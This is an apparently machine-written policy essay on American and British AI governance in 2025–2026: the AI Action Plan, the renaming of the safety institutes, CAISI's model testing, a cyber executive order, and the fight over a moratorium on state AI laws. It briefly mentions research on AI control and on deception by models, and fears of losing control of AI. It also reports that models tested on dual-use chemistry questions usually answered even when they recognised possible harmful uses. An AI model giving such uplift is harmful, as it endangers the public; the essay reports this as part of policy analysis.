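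Theft raises a similar problem, because if Chinese spies can copy a finished model, American speed helps China as well. Egan of CNAS argues that companies lack the threat intelligence to defend themselves against sophisticated states, and that the government may eventually need to make security requirements mandatory. So even someone who cares only about beating China has a reason to want security rules, though they would slow companies down a little.

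### Can the harms wait?

Governments that regulate early have to guess, so they may choose a bad threshold or guard against a danger that never arrives. Their rules may also outlast the technology they were written for. Many harms can be corrected afterwards. If a hiring program turns out to be biased, its maker can fix it, and a court can order compensation for the applicants the program rejected. When Vance spoke, AI had caused no catastrophe, and five months later the White House still called this an "early stage".

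But in the same document, the White House warned that the most powerful systems might pose new national security risks "in the near future", including help with cyberattacks and with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. That month OpenAI released an agent, a version of ChatGPT that can act on a user's behalf, and treated it as a "high" biological and chemical risk. The Center for AI Safety explained that, under the company's rules, this meant the system could give non-experts meaningful help in creating known threats. Some of these harms can't be undone, and once a company publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies.

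Events in 2026 made it harder to call the risks speculative. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) reports, based on accounts from people involved in the discussions, that Anthropic's leaders told the White House in March that the company's new system was an "unstoppable weapon". In June, after Anthropic's partners reported ways around the system's safeguards, the administration used a temporary export control to limit access for non-Americans.

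This could count as a success for the policy of waiting, since the government acted when a danger appeared, although it had to improvise. Whitford and Dress (2026), in *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan*, reported that the plan's emphasis on national security now seemed prescient, but that the White House had departed from the plan in its response and fuelled market uncertainty. Opponents of early regulation hope to avoid this kind of uncertainty.

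### How the contrast shapes the debate

Vance presented safety and opportunity as alternatives, which reduces the debate to how much speed to give up for safety. Pollsters who ask voters to choose between safety and speed build the same trade-off into their surveys.

He also put the burden of proof on the regulator. The R Street Institute praises his speech as a defence of "permissionless innovation", under which a company may release a product unless someone shows that it does harm, and contrasts this with the precautionary principle, under which the company has to show that the product is safe. Permissionless innovation works well for most software. With a powerful AI model, though, the company holds most of the evidence about what the model can do, and officials can't prove a danger without that evidence. Biden's reporting rules would have given them some of it, but Trump had repealed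 those rules three weeks before the speech.

The choice between innovation and guardrails also leaves out measures that barely slow anyone, and people who see safety as the opposite of progress may never consider them. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (2025), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI writes that planning for AI emergencies makes the country more resilient "without directly burdening innovation". Another such measure is to have companies that sell synthetic DNA check what their customers are ordering. This would make it harder to build a pathogen with a chatbot's help, and the cost would fall on DNA suppliers, not on AI developers.

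Some AI safety proposals do involve the trade-off Vance described. Some campaigners want regulation in order to pause the development of advanced AI, and requiring a government licence for every large model would also cause real delays. But Vance was wrong to treat these proposals as typical of AI safety as a whole.

### The AI Action Plan

The White House published the plan on 23 July 2025. In its introduction, the science adviser Michael Kratsios, the AI adviser David Sacks and Secretary of State Marco Rubio quoted Vance's warning that regulation could paralyse the technology. They compared AI to the space race and summed up their policy on data centres and energy as "Build, Baby, Build!" They also wrote that the government must prevent misuse and theft, and "monitor for emerging and unforeseen risks from AI".

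The plan doesn't use the phrase "AI safety", but it includes much of the work usually described that way. The White House recommended a research programme on interpretability (finding out how models reach their answers), control, and robustness against attack. It asked the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, to work with developers to examine leading models for cyber and weapons risks. One reason it gave was that hostile countries will probably soon have models with similar capabilities, so testing American models also helps the United States compete with them. It also recommended that officials prepare for AI failures that disrupt critical services and explore ways to verify where advanced chips end up.

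The White House was stricter on biosecurity than its general attitude to regulation would suggest. It wanted to require every institution that receives federal research money to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers, and to enforce that requirement instead of relying on voluntary assurances.

The administration kept the security work under new names but dropped much of the rest of what people had called AI safety. The White House told NIST, the federal standards agency, to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its guide to managing AI risk. The result was roughly the separation some researchers had wanted in 2024 between preventing catastrophes and the work on bias and content.

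The plan pleasantly surprised safety groups. The Center for AI Safety listed eight sections that would advance safety, and called them much better than the administration's rhetoric had led people to expect. Bullock told Transformer that the plan had been well received because it recognised that safety and innovation "aren't conflicting values". Vance had presented them in nearly the opposite way in Paris. Transformer also wrote that the White House had produced something both safety groups and Marc Andreessen could support.

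The praise came with reservations. Michael Kleinman of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer that the AI Action Plan was a "missed opportunity" to discuss loss of human control. The plan also did not require companies to evaluate their models, so a developer could avoid finding dangers by not looking for them. In Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan*, Raj Korpan accused the administration of turning away from safe and accountable AI while "gutting" the National Science Foundation, one of the agencies it expected to carry out the research. The Center for AI Safety worried that officials could use the plan's demand for objective models to promote their own ideology.

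Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan* found that many of the plan's provisions belonged to an emerging bipartisan consensus. It identified two others as likely to cause trouble: the requirement that agencies buy only "objective" models, and the threat to withhold money from states with burdensome AI laws, which could alienate Republicans who value state autonomy.

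The Wilson Center checked all 103 of the plan's recommendations against public records up to 27 August 2026. It counted seven as completed, 54 as partly implemented and nine as in progress, and could not verify the other 33. These figures measure administrative output, such as guidance and funding notices, and don't show whether anyone is safer.

CAISI has published evaluations of several Chinese models, including a preliminary study with its British counterpart of one model's cyber capabilities. On biosecurity, the Wilson Center found neither the new enforcement mechanism nor the planned system for DNA suppliers to share information about suspicious customers, although screening requirements from 2024 still apply to federally funded research. Work that fits the contest with China seems to have advanced further than work on biosecurity, but this compares only two areas, and some of the biosecurity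 work may be secret.

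## Renaming the British and American AI safety institutes

Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute in late 2023, and each removed "safety" from its institute's name in the first half of 2025. If the word itself was provoking the hostility, both institutes should have faced less of it as they continued testing models under their new names.

The two renamings are an imperfect test of that idea because Britain's Labour ministers liked their institute, while Trump had just repealed the order that led to the American one. The British also replaced "safety" with "security", and the Americans replaced it with "standards and innovation". Both governments changed their institutes' instructions at the same time as the names.

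### Britain chooses "security"

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced the British institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, three days after Vance's speech in Paris. According to the UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the name reflects a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle also gave it a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office on problems such as the use of AI to make sexual images of children.

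Kyle said, "The work of the AI Security Institute won't change," and the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called the change a significant departure, because the institute's stated goal in 2023 was to explore all the risks. Both accounts could be right if the staff were mostly testing for weapons and cyber risks anyway, since Kyle would then have removed a part of the mandate that they weren't using much.

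Kyle (2025) gave more detail ten days later in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee. Other parts of the department would deal with bias, through a programme called the Fairness Innovation Challenge and work on AI assurance, so the government was moving the subject elsewhere rather than abandoning it. Kyle also warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and that Britain could not ignore this. This is the fear of losing control of AI that Andreessen had dismissed, and Kyle listed it as a security concern.

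Kyle didn't describe the new name as a gesture to Washington, though the timing could suggest one, and ministers are unlikely to have planned a joint team with the Home Office in three days. The AI Now Institute (2025), which studies the social effects of AI, also criticised the change. It saw the British institute's partnership with a Ministry of Defence laboratory as a sign that Britain was turning to military uses of advanced AI, and warned that vulnerabilities in the systems themselves could threaten national security.

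The AI Security Institute has been productive since it was renamed. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release. The institute has also found that two recent open-weight models had about the same cyber capabilities as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Its study of how chatbots persuade people appeared in *Science*. Persuasion isn't a conventional security topic, so the renaming doesn't seem to have narrowed the institute's research much.

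### The American institute loses "safety"

In February 2025 the American institute's supporters feared it would close. The administration was cutting jobs at NIST, the institute's parent agency. Fortune (2025) quoted Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, as saying that eliminating the institute "would do nothing to make U.S. AI companies more competitive".

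The institute changed what it asked of its outside partners before it changed its name. WIRED reported on their new agreement in March, in a story that EMEA Tribune republished as *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*. NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of partners. It now asked them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". It had also dropped work on tools for tracing where digital content comes from and labelling synthetic content, and it wanted one group to develop testing tools that would "expand America's global AI position".

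One researcher, who asked WIRED not to publish their name, predicted that AI would become "unfair, discriminatory, unsafe". Stella Biderman, who runs EleutherAI, a non-profit that worked with the institute, said the changes came more or less straight from the White House. She was not surprised that "rewriting the plan was necessary to continue to exist". WIRED said it was unclear whether the wording would affect most of the researchers' work.

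The British and American governments therefore handled bias differently. Kyle removed the subject from the British institute's remit, which took the institute out of the argument about speech. NIST replaced the left's word for the problem, "fairness", with the right's, "ideological bias", which kept its partners in the argument but on the other side. *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* (Whitford, 2025) reported in April that the directive was raising questions about how Republican priorities would shape research at an agency that had long guarded its apolitical reputation.

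Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced the name CAISI on 3 June. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He then promised that CAISI would keep AI systems "secure to our national security standards". If he meant the complaint literally, he was attacking a justification he then used himself, though he may have meant to say "safety".

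Lutnick instructed CAISI to be the industry's main contact in government, sign voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security. It would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also compare American systems with those of adversaries and look for backdoors in the adversaries' systems. Lutnick also told it to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, which has little to do with testing.

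According to WIRED, part of the institute's job under Biden was to determine whether models could become deceptive and dangerous as they advanced. Lutnick's list doesn't include this, although the words "such as" mean the list may not be complete.

### Before and after

In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the American institute access to major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. CAISI renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit Lutnick's instructions, and in May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that it had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. The total may include work from the Biden years. Developers often supply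 versions with fewer safeguards or none, so that refusals don't hide what a model can do.

CAISI does this on very little money. Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, puts that at about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports a smaller funding gap, in which the British institute receives almost six times as much money, and adds that it employs more than three times as many people.

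| | Britain before | Britain since February 2025 | United States before | United States since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mandate** | All the risks of AI | Serious risks with security implications, including crime | From nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills | "Demonstrable" national security risks, help for industry, and resistance to foreign regulation |
| **Budget and staff** | — | Six to eight times CAISI's budget and over three times its staff | — | Up to $10 million for fiscal 2026 |
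| **Company agreements** | Voluntary access to models | Voluntary access; a research agreement with Google DeepMind; a government agreement with Anthropic, mostly about public services | Anthropic and OpenAI (August 2024) | New terms for earlier partners; Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (May 2026) |
| **Kinds of tests** | Dangerous capabilities, with biased outputs and discrimination also in scope | Weapons, cyber, criminal misuse, persuasion | Weapons, cyber, deception by models | Cyber, biological and chemical risks; foreign models and backdoors |
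| **Topics dropped** | — | Bias and freedom of speech | — | Fairness, "responsible AI", and the tracing and labelling of synthetic content; deception by models is missing from the task list |

### The 2026 order on voluntary testing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company restricted it to a small group of trusted partners. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then the outgoing chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with the heads of Wall Street firms to warn them about it, according to Fortune (2026). The White House began drafting an order on AI and cybersecurity.

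Trump planned to sign the executive order on 21 May but put it off, saying he didn't like "certain aspects" of it. In *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, an article for the conservative Daily Signal, Mitchell (2026) noted reports that David Sacks, by then Trump's former AI adviser, and other technology leaders had called the president beforehand. Lennett (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the White House had been close enough to signing to invite leading AI executives.

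White House officials described the division to TechCentral.ie. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and a senior colleague, Emil Michael, were among the "AI hawks", who feared that others would abuse the technology and wanted to keep it from China. Bessent and Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, were in a middle camp that wanted companies to voluntarily show new models to the government first. Sacks was sceptical of government intervention in general. Wiles and Bessent revived the order with Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*.

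Trump signed the order on 2 June as Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He gave officials 60 days to set up a voluntary process. They were to build a classified set of tests for a model's cyber capabilities and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether each model qualifies. A company can ask for this decision while it is still developing a model. If the model qualifies, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and can work with officials to choose those partners. Trump also wrote that nothing in this part of the order authorises a compulsory licence.

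The lobbying firm BGR's analysis *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) found two notable changes from the May draft. The draft had given the government 90 days, which some people in the industry wanted to cut to 14. Trump also added the commerce secretary to the officials whom the agencies must consult.

That addition is the closest CAISI comes to having a role. The Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency run the process, and they consult the commerce secretary through the director of NIST. Trump didn't mention CAISI in the order, although its staff had been testing models for cyber risks for some time. The order covers only cyber capabilities, so it doesn't provide for testing whether a model could help someone make a pathogen or evade human control.

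Observers disagreed about who had won. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the order was a mistake and called it "a fairly major win for the safety contingent", as quoted in Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. He expected it to grow into a licensing system and objected strongly to keeping the details classified. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argued that people who want AI built faster were still in charge. Ball based his view on Sacks's defeat in the fight over the order, while CSIS based its view on the order requiring nothing of companies. Dave Kasten, another policy commentator, thought 30 days was a reasonable compromise but saw a larger gap with models that companies use only internally. Anthropic's own staff had been using Mythos for about a month before the government knew what it could do,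 and Kasten asked how much officials would learn about such models.

### CAISI stops publishing

CAISI had problems even before the order. In April the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributed this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, where Burns had worked. In May the Commerce Department deleted a web page about the new testing agreements and did not explain why. Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July, three months after his selection, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026).

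In June officials told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the models it reviewed while they carried out Trump's order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed the Wall Street Journal's report and described a fight inside the White House over who reviews the most powerful models and how much the public sees.

Some of CAISI's defenders were Republicans. On 30 June Senator Ted Budd of North Carolina asked the White House to let it publish again (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). In his letter, he argued that open findings help other researchers, and he praised CAISI's public comparisons of leading Chinese and American models and its research on security vulnerabilities (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026). His case for publication is a good one to make to an administration preoccupied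 with China, since a report on a Chinese model's flaws will deter few customers if it stays secret.

Days earlier, the House science committee had voted unanimously for a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would put CAISI into law, rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorise $20 million a year. Obernolte called that sum "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it until the committee could work out what CAISI needed.

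The administration has since renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), to match Trump's preferred term for AI. In November ABC News reported that it was still not publishing its research and had no permanent director. ABC also reported, citing two anonymous former officials, that officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared the White House would soften findings to please the industry, while others thought being closer to the president might bring the centre more money and influence.

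The testing continues, and the public can still learn about some of it from companies. In October Scale AI, which builds tests for AI models, released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that it developed with the centre. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the government chose chemistry. The questions are ambiguous because the same process could make a useful substance or a harmful one, and the test is meant to measure how much a model would help a novice. Scale tried about 30 leading models, and the best answered roughly 67% correctly. The models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might have a harmful use.

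### Did the new name protect the testing?

Those who believe the new name saved the institute's work can point out that its future looked precarious in February 2025, yet within 15 months it had agreements to test models from most of the leading American developers. These included Musk's xAI, although Fortune had reported that his companies were notably absent from the original institute's programme. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie described the change at the time as "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". The unanimous committee vote also suggests that the name CAISI doesn't put Republicans off.

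But Trump had left the institute open under its old name for more than four months after he repealed Biden's order, so the word "safety" evidently wasn't enough to make him close it. Nobody knows whether he would have closed it later. By 2026 Republicans also had a new reason to support testing, because Mythos had shown that a model could threaten the banking system.

Carvao (2025), writing for the Harvard Kennedy School, argued, by contrast, that the American renaming marked a turn from "long-term risk mitigation and public accountability" towards speed and competition. The evidence on the mandate mostly supports this. NIST dropped fairness and the labelling of synthetic content, and the word "demonstrable" is a poor fit for the danger of losing control of AI, because a test is most useful before anyone has seen the harm happen. Researchers had asked for some narrowing in 2024, and Britain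 narrowed its institute's mandate while still including loss of control.

The accountability problem Carvao raises is harder to attribute to the name. CAISI kept publishing for a year after the renaming and stopped only when the administration began to carry out the June 2026 order. There may be an indirect connection, since justifying testing as national security work gives intelligence agencies, which work in secret, a claim to run it. But this doesn't have to happen. Britain's institute has "security" in its name and works with the Ministry of Defence, yet it publishes regularly. It also has far more money than CAISI and a government that wants it to succeed.

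Even so, the British institute depends on the cooperation of American companies and the US government. In September 2026 the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from it until US agencies had finished their own reviews, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount. The institute regained access after 17 days. It has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, and CAISI's agreements with developers are also voluntary.

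## Republican opposition to a ban on state AI laws

In May 2025, shortly before the US AI Safety Institute dropped "safety" from its name, House Republicans voted to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate removed the ban 99 to 1 about six weeks later, after Republican governors, several senators, and the hosts and guests of a popular right-wing podcast opposed it. Many of these opponents defended rules that AI safety advocates also wanted, but they hardly ever used the phrase "AI safety".

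### The House text and Cruz's revision

The idea came from the R Street Institute, the think tank that had welcomed Vance's Paris speech. Nguyen writes in *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium* that R Street had "virtually written the blueprint" in 2024, and names its analyst Adam Thierer as one of the original proponents. Supporters argued that Congress needed time to write one national law, and that companies shouldn't have to satisfy 50 different states in the meantime. Brown and O'Brien (2025) report in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* that Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar complaint to Senator Ted Cruz of Texas at a hearing in May.

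House Republicans put the moratorium into the One Big Beautiful Bill, Trump's package of tax and spending measures. With some exceptions, it would have barred states for ten years from enforcing any law, existing or new, "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision* noted that the definition was broad enough to include facial recognition. The House offered no federal rules to replace the state ones.

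The package passed by 215 votes to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who could have stopped it by voting no, admitted about two weeks later that she hadn't known about the AI ban on pages 278 and 279 when she voted for it. She told Fox News that she should have been able to trust her party not to destroy federalism.

A budget bill can pass the Senate with a simple majority instead of the 60 votes most bills need, but its contents must directly affect the budget, and a plain ban on state laws doesn't. So on 5 June Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, changed the ban to a condition on funding, under which states could share in a $500 million fund for AI infrastructure only if they gave up regulating AI for ten years (The Texas Tribune, 2025). Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, warned that a loophole put all $42 billion of federal broadband funding at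 risk. Cruz's office said the programme was "optional" and that general laws, such as those on consumer protection, would still apply (Senate Commerce Committee, *Chairman Cruz Releases Updated Budget Reconciliation Text*).

Axios (2025) reported that by 23 June the bill called the measure a "temporary pause" instead of a "moratorium". There is no sign that the new name won anyone over, but its effect is hard to judge because the substance may have changed too. An advocacy group that read the new text thought it gave the administration more power to withhold broadband money.

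### The governors' letter and the failed compromise

Seventeen Republican governors (2025), led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked congressional leaders on 27 June to remove the provision. Sanders had been Trump's press secretary, and the governors praised the rest of the bill at length, so the letter was hard to dismiss as an attack on the president. They described measures their states had already taken, such as Arkansas's ban on sexually explicit AI images of real people and Utah's requirement that companies disclose when someone is dealing with an AI. The governors accepted that the country was competing with China, but wrote that it "should not sacrifice the health, safety, and prosperity of its people". Thirty-seven state attorneys general also objected to the provision.

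Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had been one of the ban's main critics. Her state's ELVIS Act protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices, and she had spent years on a bill to protect children online. Over the weekend of 28 June she and Cruz agreed on a shorter, five-year pause, with exemptions for laws on child safety and on artists' voices and likenesses. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* cited a Politico report that Blackburn hoped the deal would help her bill get through Cruz's committee.

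Critics said that a state still could not enforce an exempted law if the law placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. The Institute for Law & AI circulated an analysis suggesting that the exemptions might not do what Blackburn wanted, and advocacy groups sent the analysis to Senate leaders.

On Monday morning Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer who runs the Article III Project, an advocacy group, asked Steve Bannon for the first hour of Bannon's show, *War Room*. Bannon, a former Trump adviser, had assumed the matter was settled. The two men spent the day attacking what they called "AI amnesty" for technology companies. Davis told Nguyen that 3,000 people contacted their senators 9,000 times, and that he had urged Trump's team not to endorse the compromise. That evening Blackburn withdrew from the deal, saying it could let Big Tech "continue to exploit kids, creators, and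 conservatives". She and Cantwell then filed an amendment to remove the whole provision.

Republican staff, lobbyists and an official at the Future of Life Institute credited Bannon and Davis, though the institute had its own reasons to want some of the credit. Blackburn's office disputed that Bannon had changed her mind. She had a good reason to change it without him, because the legal analysis suggested that she had traded away protections she thought she was keeping.

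### Why the vote overstates agreement

On Monday morning, Republicans seemed to have enough votes to pass the five-year version of the ban. The Senate voted to remove it after 4 a.m. on Tuesday, and dozens of senators are unlikely to have changed their minds about its merits overnight.

They had more practical reasons. Blackburn, Josh Hawley and Rand Paul had brought the opponents to 50 votes, by Nguyen's count, and Susan Collins of Maine then gave them a majority. Trump, who according to Cruz had called the compromise "a terrific agreement", said nothing in public. Once the ban was certain to lose, a Republican who voted to keep it would have angered *War Room*'s audience without saving the ban. Cruz voted to remove it too. He had offered to accept the amendment by voice vote, which leaves no record of how each senator voted, but Blackburn asked for a recorded vote, according to Axios (2025).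 The only senator who voted to keep the ban, Thom Tillis of North Carolina, opposed the entire budget bill, so even he may not have been defending the ban.

Most Republican senators interviewed for NOTUS's *Hawley Says He'll 'Do Everything I Can to Kill' the AI Provision* soon after the House vote were receptive to preventing a patchwork of state laws. Mike Rounds of South Dakota said that a "hodgepodge" of rules would slow AI development and help America's adversaries. At least five Republican senators had opposed the ban before it was clearly going to fail: Blackburn, Hawley, Paul, Collins and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin. The number who actually disliked the policy is therefore between five and the 52 who voted against it, and probably closer to five.

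The governors are better evidence of conservative opposition because they signed the letter while the ban still looked likely to pass, and they had nothing obvious to gain from annoying the White House.

### What the opponents said

| Opponent | Main reasons | Words for what they wanted, or wanted to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Josh Hawley | People's control of their personal data; artists' rights; states' power to protect both | "individual rights" |
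| Marsha Blackburn | Children; artists; censorship of conservatives; distrust of Big Tech; states acting before Congress | "common sense safeguards" |
| Marjorie Taylor Greene | Federalism; the unknown abilities of future AI | "state rights" |
| Sarah Huckabee Sanders and 16 other governors | Children; consumers; copyright and likeness; federalism | "smart regulations", "commonsense protections" |
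| Steve Bannon | Distrust of the people who run AI companies; red states forced to choose between AI laws and rural internet | "completely unregulated AI" |

Only the defence of state power appears in all five rows. That makes it useful for holding a coalition together, but it concerns who should make the rules, so a person can accept it and still want no rules in their own state. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, defended state power and also wanted some regulation. She called Cruz's proposal "federal overreach", and told Woolf, in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, that she wanted Texas to regulate lightly but with guardrails for children. "I just think it's really important that we don't beta-test on our kids," she said.

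Distrust of technology companies took two forms. Bannon told Nguyen that he objected to leaving AI to a handful of men who didn't have the country's interests at heart, not to AI itself. According to Axios (2025), Davis told Bannon's audience that the ban would give Big Tech "the green light to censor conservatives" because it could block laws in states such as Florida and Texas. Conservatives had usually argued, as Andreessen did, that governments would use safety rules to control AI systems' output, whereas Davis feared what companies would do without rules. Cruz kept to the older argument after his defeat, blaming, among others, "radical left-wing groups" that wanted to use state rules to "mandate woke AI". He did not mention the Republican governors.

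Workers hardly came up. The governors noted that AI would change jobs but gave no examples of laws to protect them, and the clearest argument about jobs came from the AFL-CIO, the union federation. The theme became more prominent later in the year. In December, *Trump is betting his presidency on AI. Can he sell it?* (Smith, 2025) described the story that Bannon and Tucker Carlson had been telling, in which Californian oligarchs release a product that takes Americans' jobs, stunts their children's minds and replaces their religion.

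Greene came closest to the fears of safety researchers when she wrote that nobody knew what AI would be able to do in ten years and that giving it "free rein" was "potentially dangerous". Joe Allen, a regular on *War Room*, went further and told Woolf that trying to create something greater than the human mind was "among the most blasphemous endeavors". Brendan Steinhauser, a conservative campaign strategist who now runs the Alliance for Secure AI, saw the same religious objection among evangelicals, who believe that God gave humans a special place and that nothing should supersede them. Researchers who fear losing control of AI could support the same limit on advanced models as pastors concerned about man's place in creation, even if neither group finds the other's reasoning convincing.

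The phrase "AI safety" doesn't appear in Greene's post, in the governors' letter, in Blackburn's article on her victory, or in the remarks by Hawley and Bannon quoted by NOTUS and Nguyen. Woolf's headline contains it, but none of the conservatives Woolf interviewed used it. They talked about safeguards, guardrails and protections, usually naming who would benefit, such as children or musicians.

The seventeen Republican governors didn't avoid the word "safety" altogether. They wrote that people would be at risk until "basic rules ensuring safety and fairness" took effect. NIST had dropped both words from its list of skills for research partners three months earlier. The governors presumably meant something different by fairness, such as a singer's right not to have her voice copied, but they evidently didn't object to either word in a letter about Arkansas and Utah.

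### Whose victory was it?

AI safety groups had campaigned hard against the ban, and Transformer gave them a good deal of credit for the result, but called it a victory for "anti-tech groups" more than for AI safety. Blackburn had been willing to accept the ban when she thought it spared laws on children and artists, and she abandoned the deal only when she learned that it might not. Transformer guessed that a ban aimed only at laws like SB 1047, a vetoed California bill on extreme risks from the largest models, would have passed.

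Blackburn's deal with Cruz is strong evidence for this view, since it would have blocked state laws on catastrophic risk without mentioning them. The governors' examples also support it, because they concern images, copyright and disclosure. However, Greene and others who objected on grounds of federalism would still have objected to a narrower ban, and four Republican votes were enough to defeat a ban. Many conservatives backed rules that safety advocates also wanted, and blocked a ban that both groups disliked, but few did so because they feared a catastrophe.

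The Alliance for Secure AI had tried to bring the fear of superhuman AI "going rogue" into the debate. It planned advertisements on Fox News streaming and Newsmax reminding conservatives that people on their own side, including Cruz, had warned about this. Using conservative messengers was sensible, though there is no measure of whether the advertisements changed any votes.

### The conservative case for limits and the free-market reply

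The Heritage Foundation, usually an ally of Republican administrations, opposed the ban on family and constitutional grounds. Heritage's *Federal AI Power Grab Could End State Protections for Kids and Workers* argues that the ban would override reasonable state laws against "Big Tech's worst abuses" while Congress offered nothing in their place. It adds that the ban would weaken state legislatures, which Heritage regards as the proper defenders of children and working families.

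Blackburn also wrote, in *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win for Children* (2025), that states can respond quickly to a new problem and that Congress can later turn the best of their solutions into a national standard. Her argument favors letting states act first but leaves room for preemption, meaning federal action that overrides state laws. She said that states should keep their powers "until" Congress passes preemptive laws of its own, including her children's bill.

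By September 2026 the argument had become more alarming. Nicastro (2026) opens *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?*, an essay in *The American Conservative*, by saying that the end of human civilisation has become "a little more thinkable". He cites an Anthropic employee who resigned believing that the company's work could kill everyone within the decade, and a senior colleague who agreed that the danger was real. He calls "beat China" the "master rationale" of people who want AI developed without constraint. That same week Bannon and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders headlined a "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington. The name suits the movement because it covers jobs, children, religion and extinction without sounding like earlier groups that campaigned on those subjects.

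Free-market conservatives saw the Senate vote as a serious mistake. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* counted nearly 100 state AI laws that would stay in force and nearly 1,000 more pending proposals. Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio had told the Associated Press in May that "AI doesn't understand state borders" and that the constitution gives Congress the power over interstate commerce (Fortune, 2025). Thierer worried about the movement as much as the laws. After the vote he wrote that Trump's plan to build enough computing power to counter China was "directly threatened by a populist movement", which he accused of wanting to destroy the technology sector.

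The patchwork argument is much stronger for some laws than for others. Developers usually train one model for the whole country and can't cheaply build a different one for each state, so a state that tells them how to train or test their models in effect makes rules for everybody. A law against making sexual images of a real person doesn't have this problem. Arkansas can prosecute offenders in Arkansas without changing how anyone in California builds a model. The governors said the House ban would have blocked both kinds of law.

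Thierer's description of the opponents is also too sweeping. Some of Bannon's allies probably want to stop the AI industry, but the governors called it a "critical sector" and said they wanted it to grow.

The two sides disagree most about whether Congress will act. A pause in state regulation does little harm if a national law is a year away, but it means a decade without rules if Congress takes ten years. Blackburn pointed out that Congress had failed to pass laws on online privacy and on imitations of artists' voices. Cruz could reply that Congress had just passed his bill requiring platforms to take down intimate images shared without consent, including AI-generated ones. But that law is narrow, and a ban on state laws with no federal replacement would have reduced the pressure on Congress to pass more.

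### The December 2025 order

The White House and its allies tried again in the autumn, this time by adding preemption to the annual defence bill. Republicans were divided, and their leaders dropped the provision. Trump posted on 8 December that there must be "only One Rulebook" if America was to stay ahead in AI, as Adams (2025) reported for the *Daily Signal*. Three days later he signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025).

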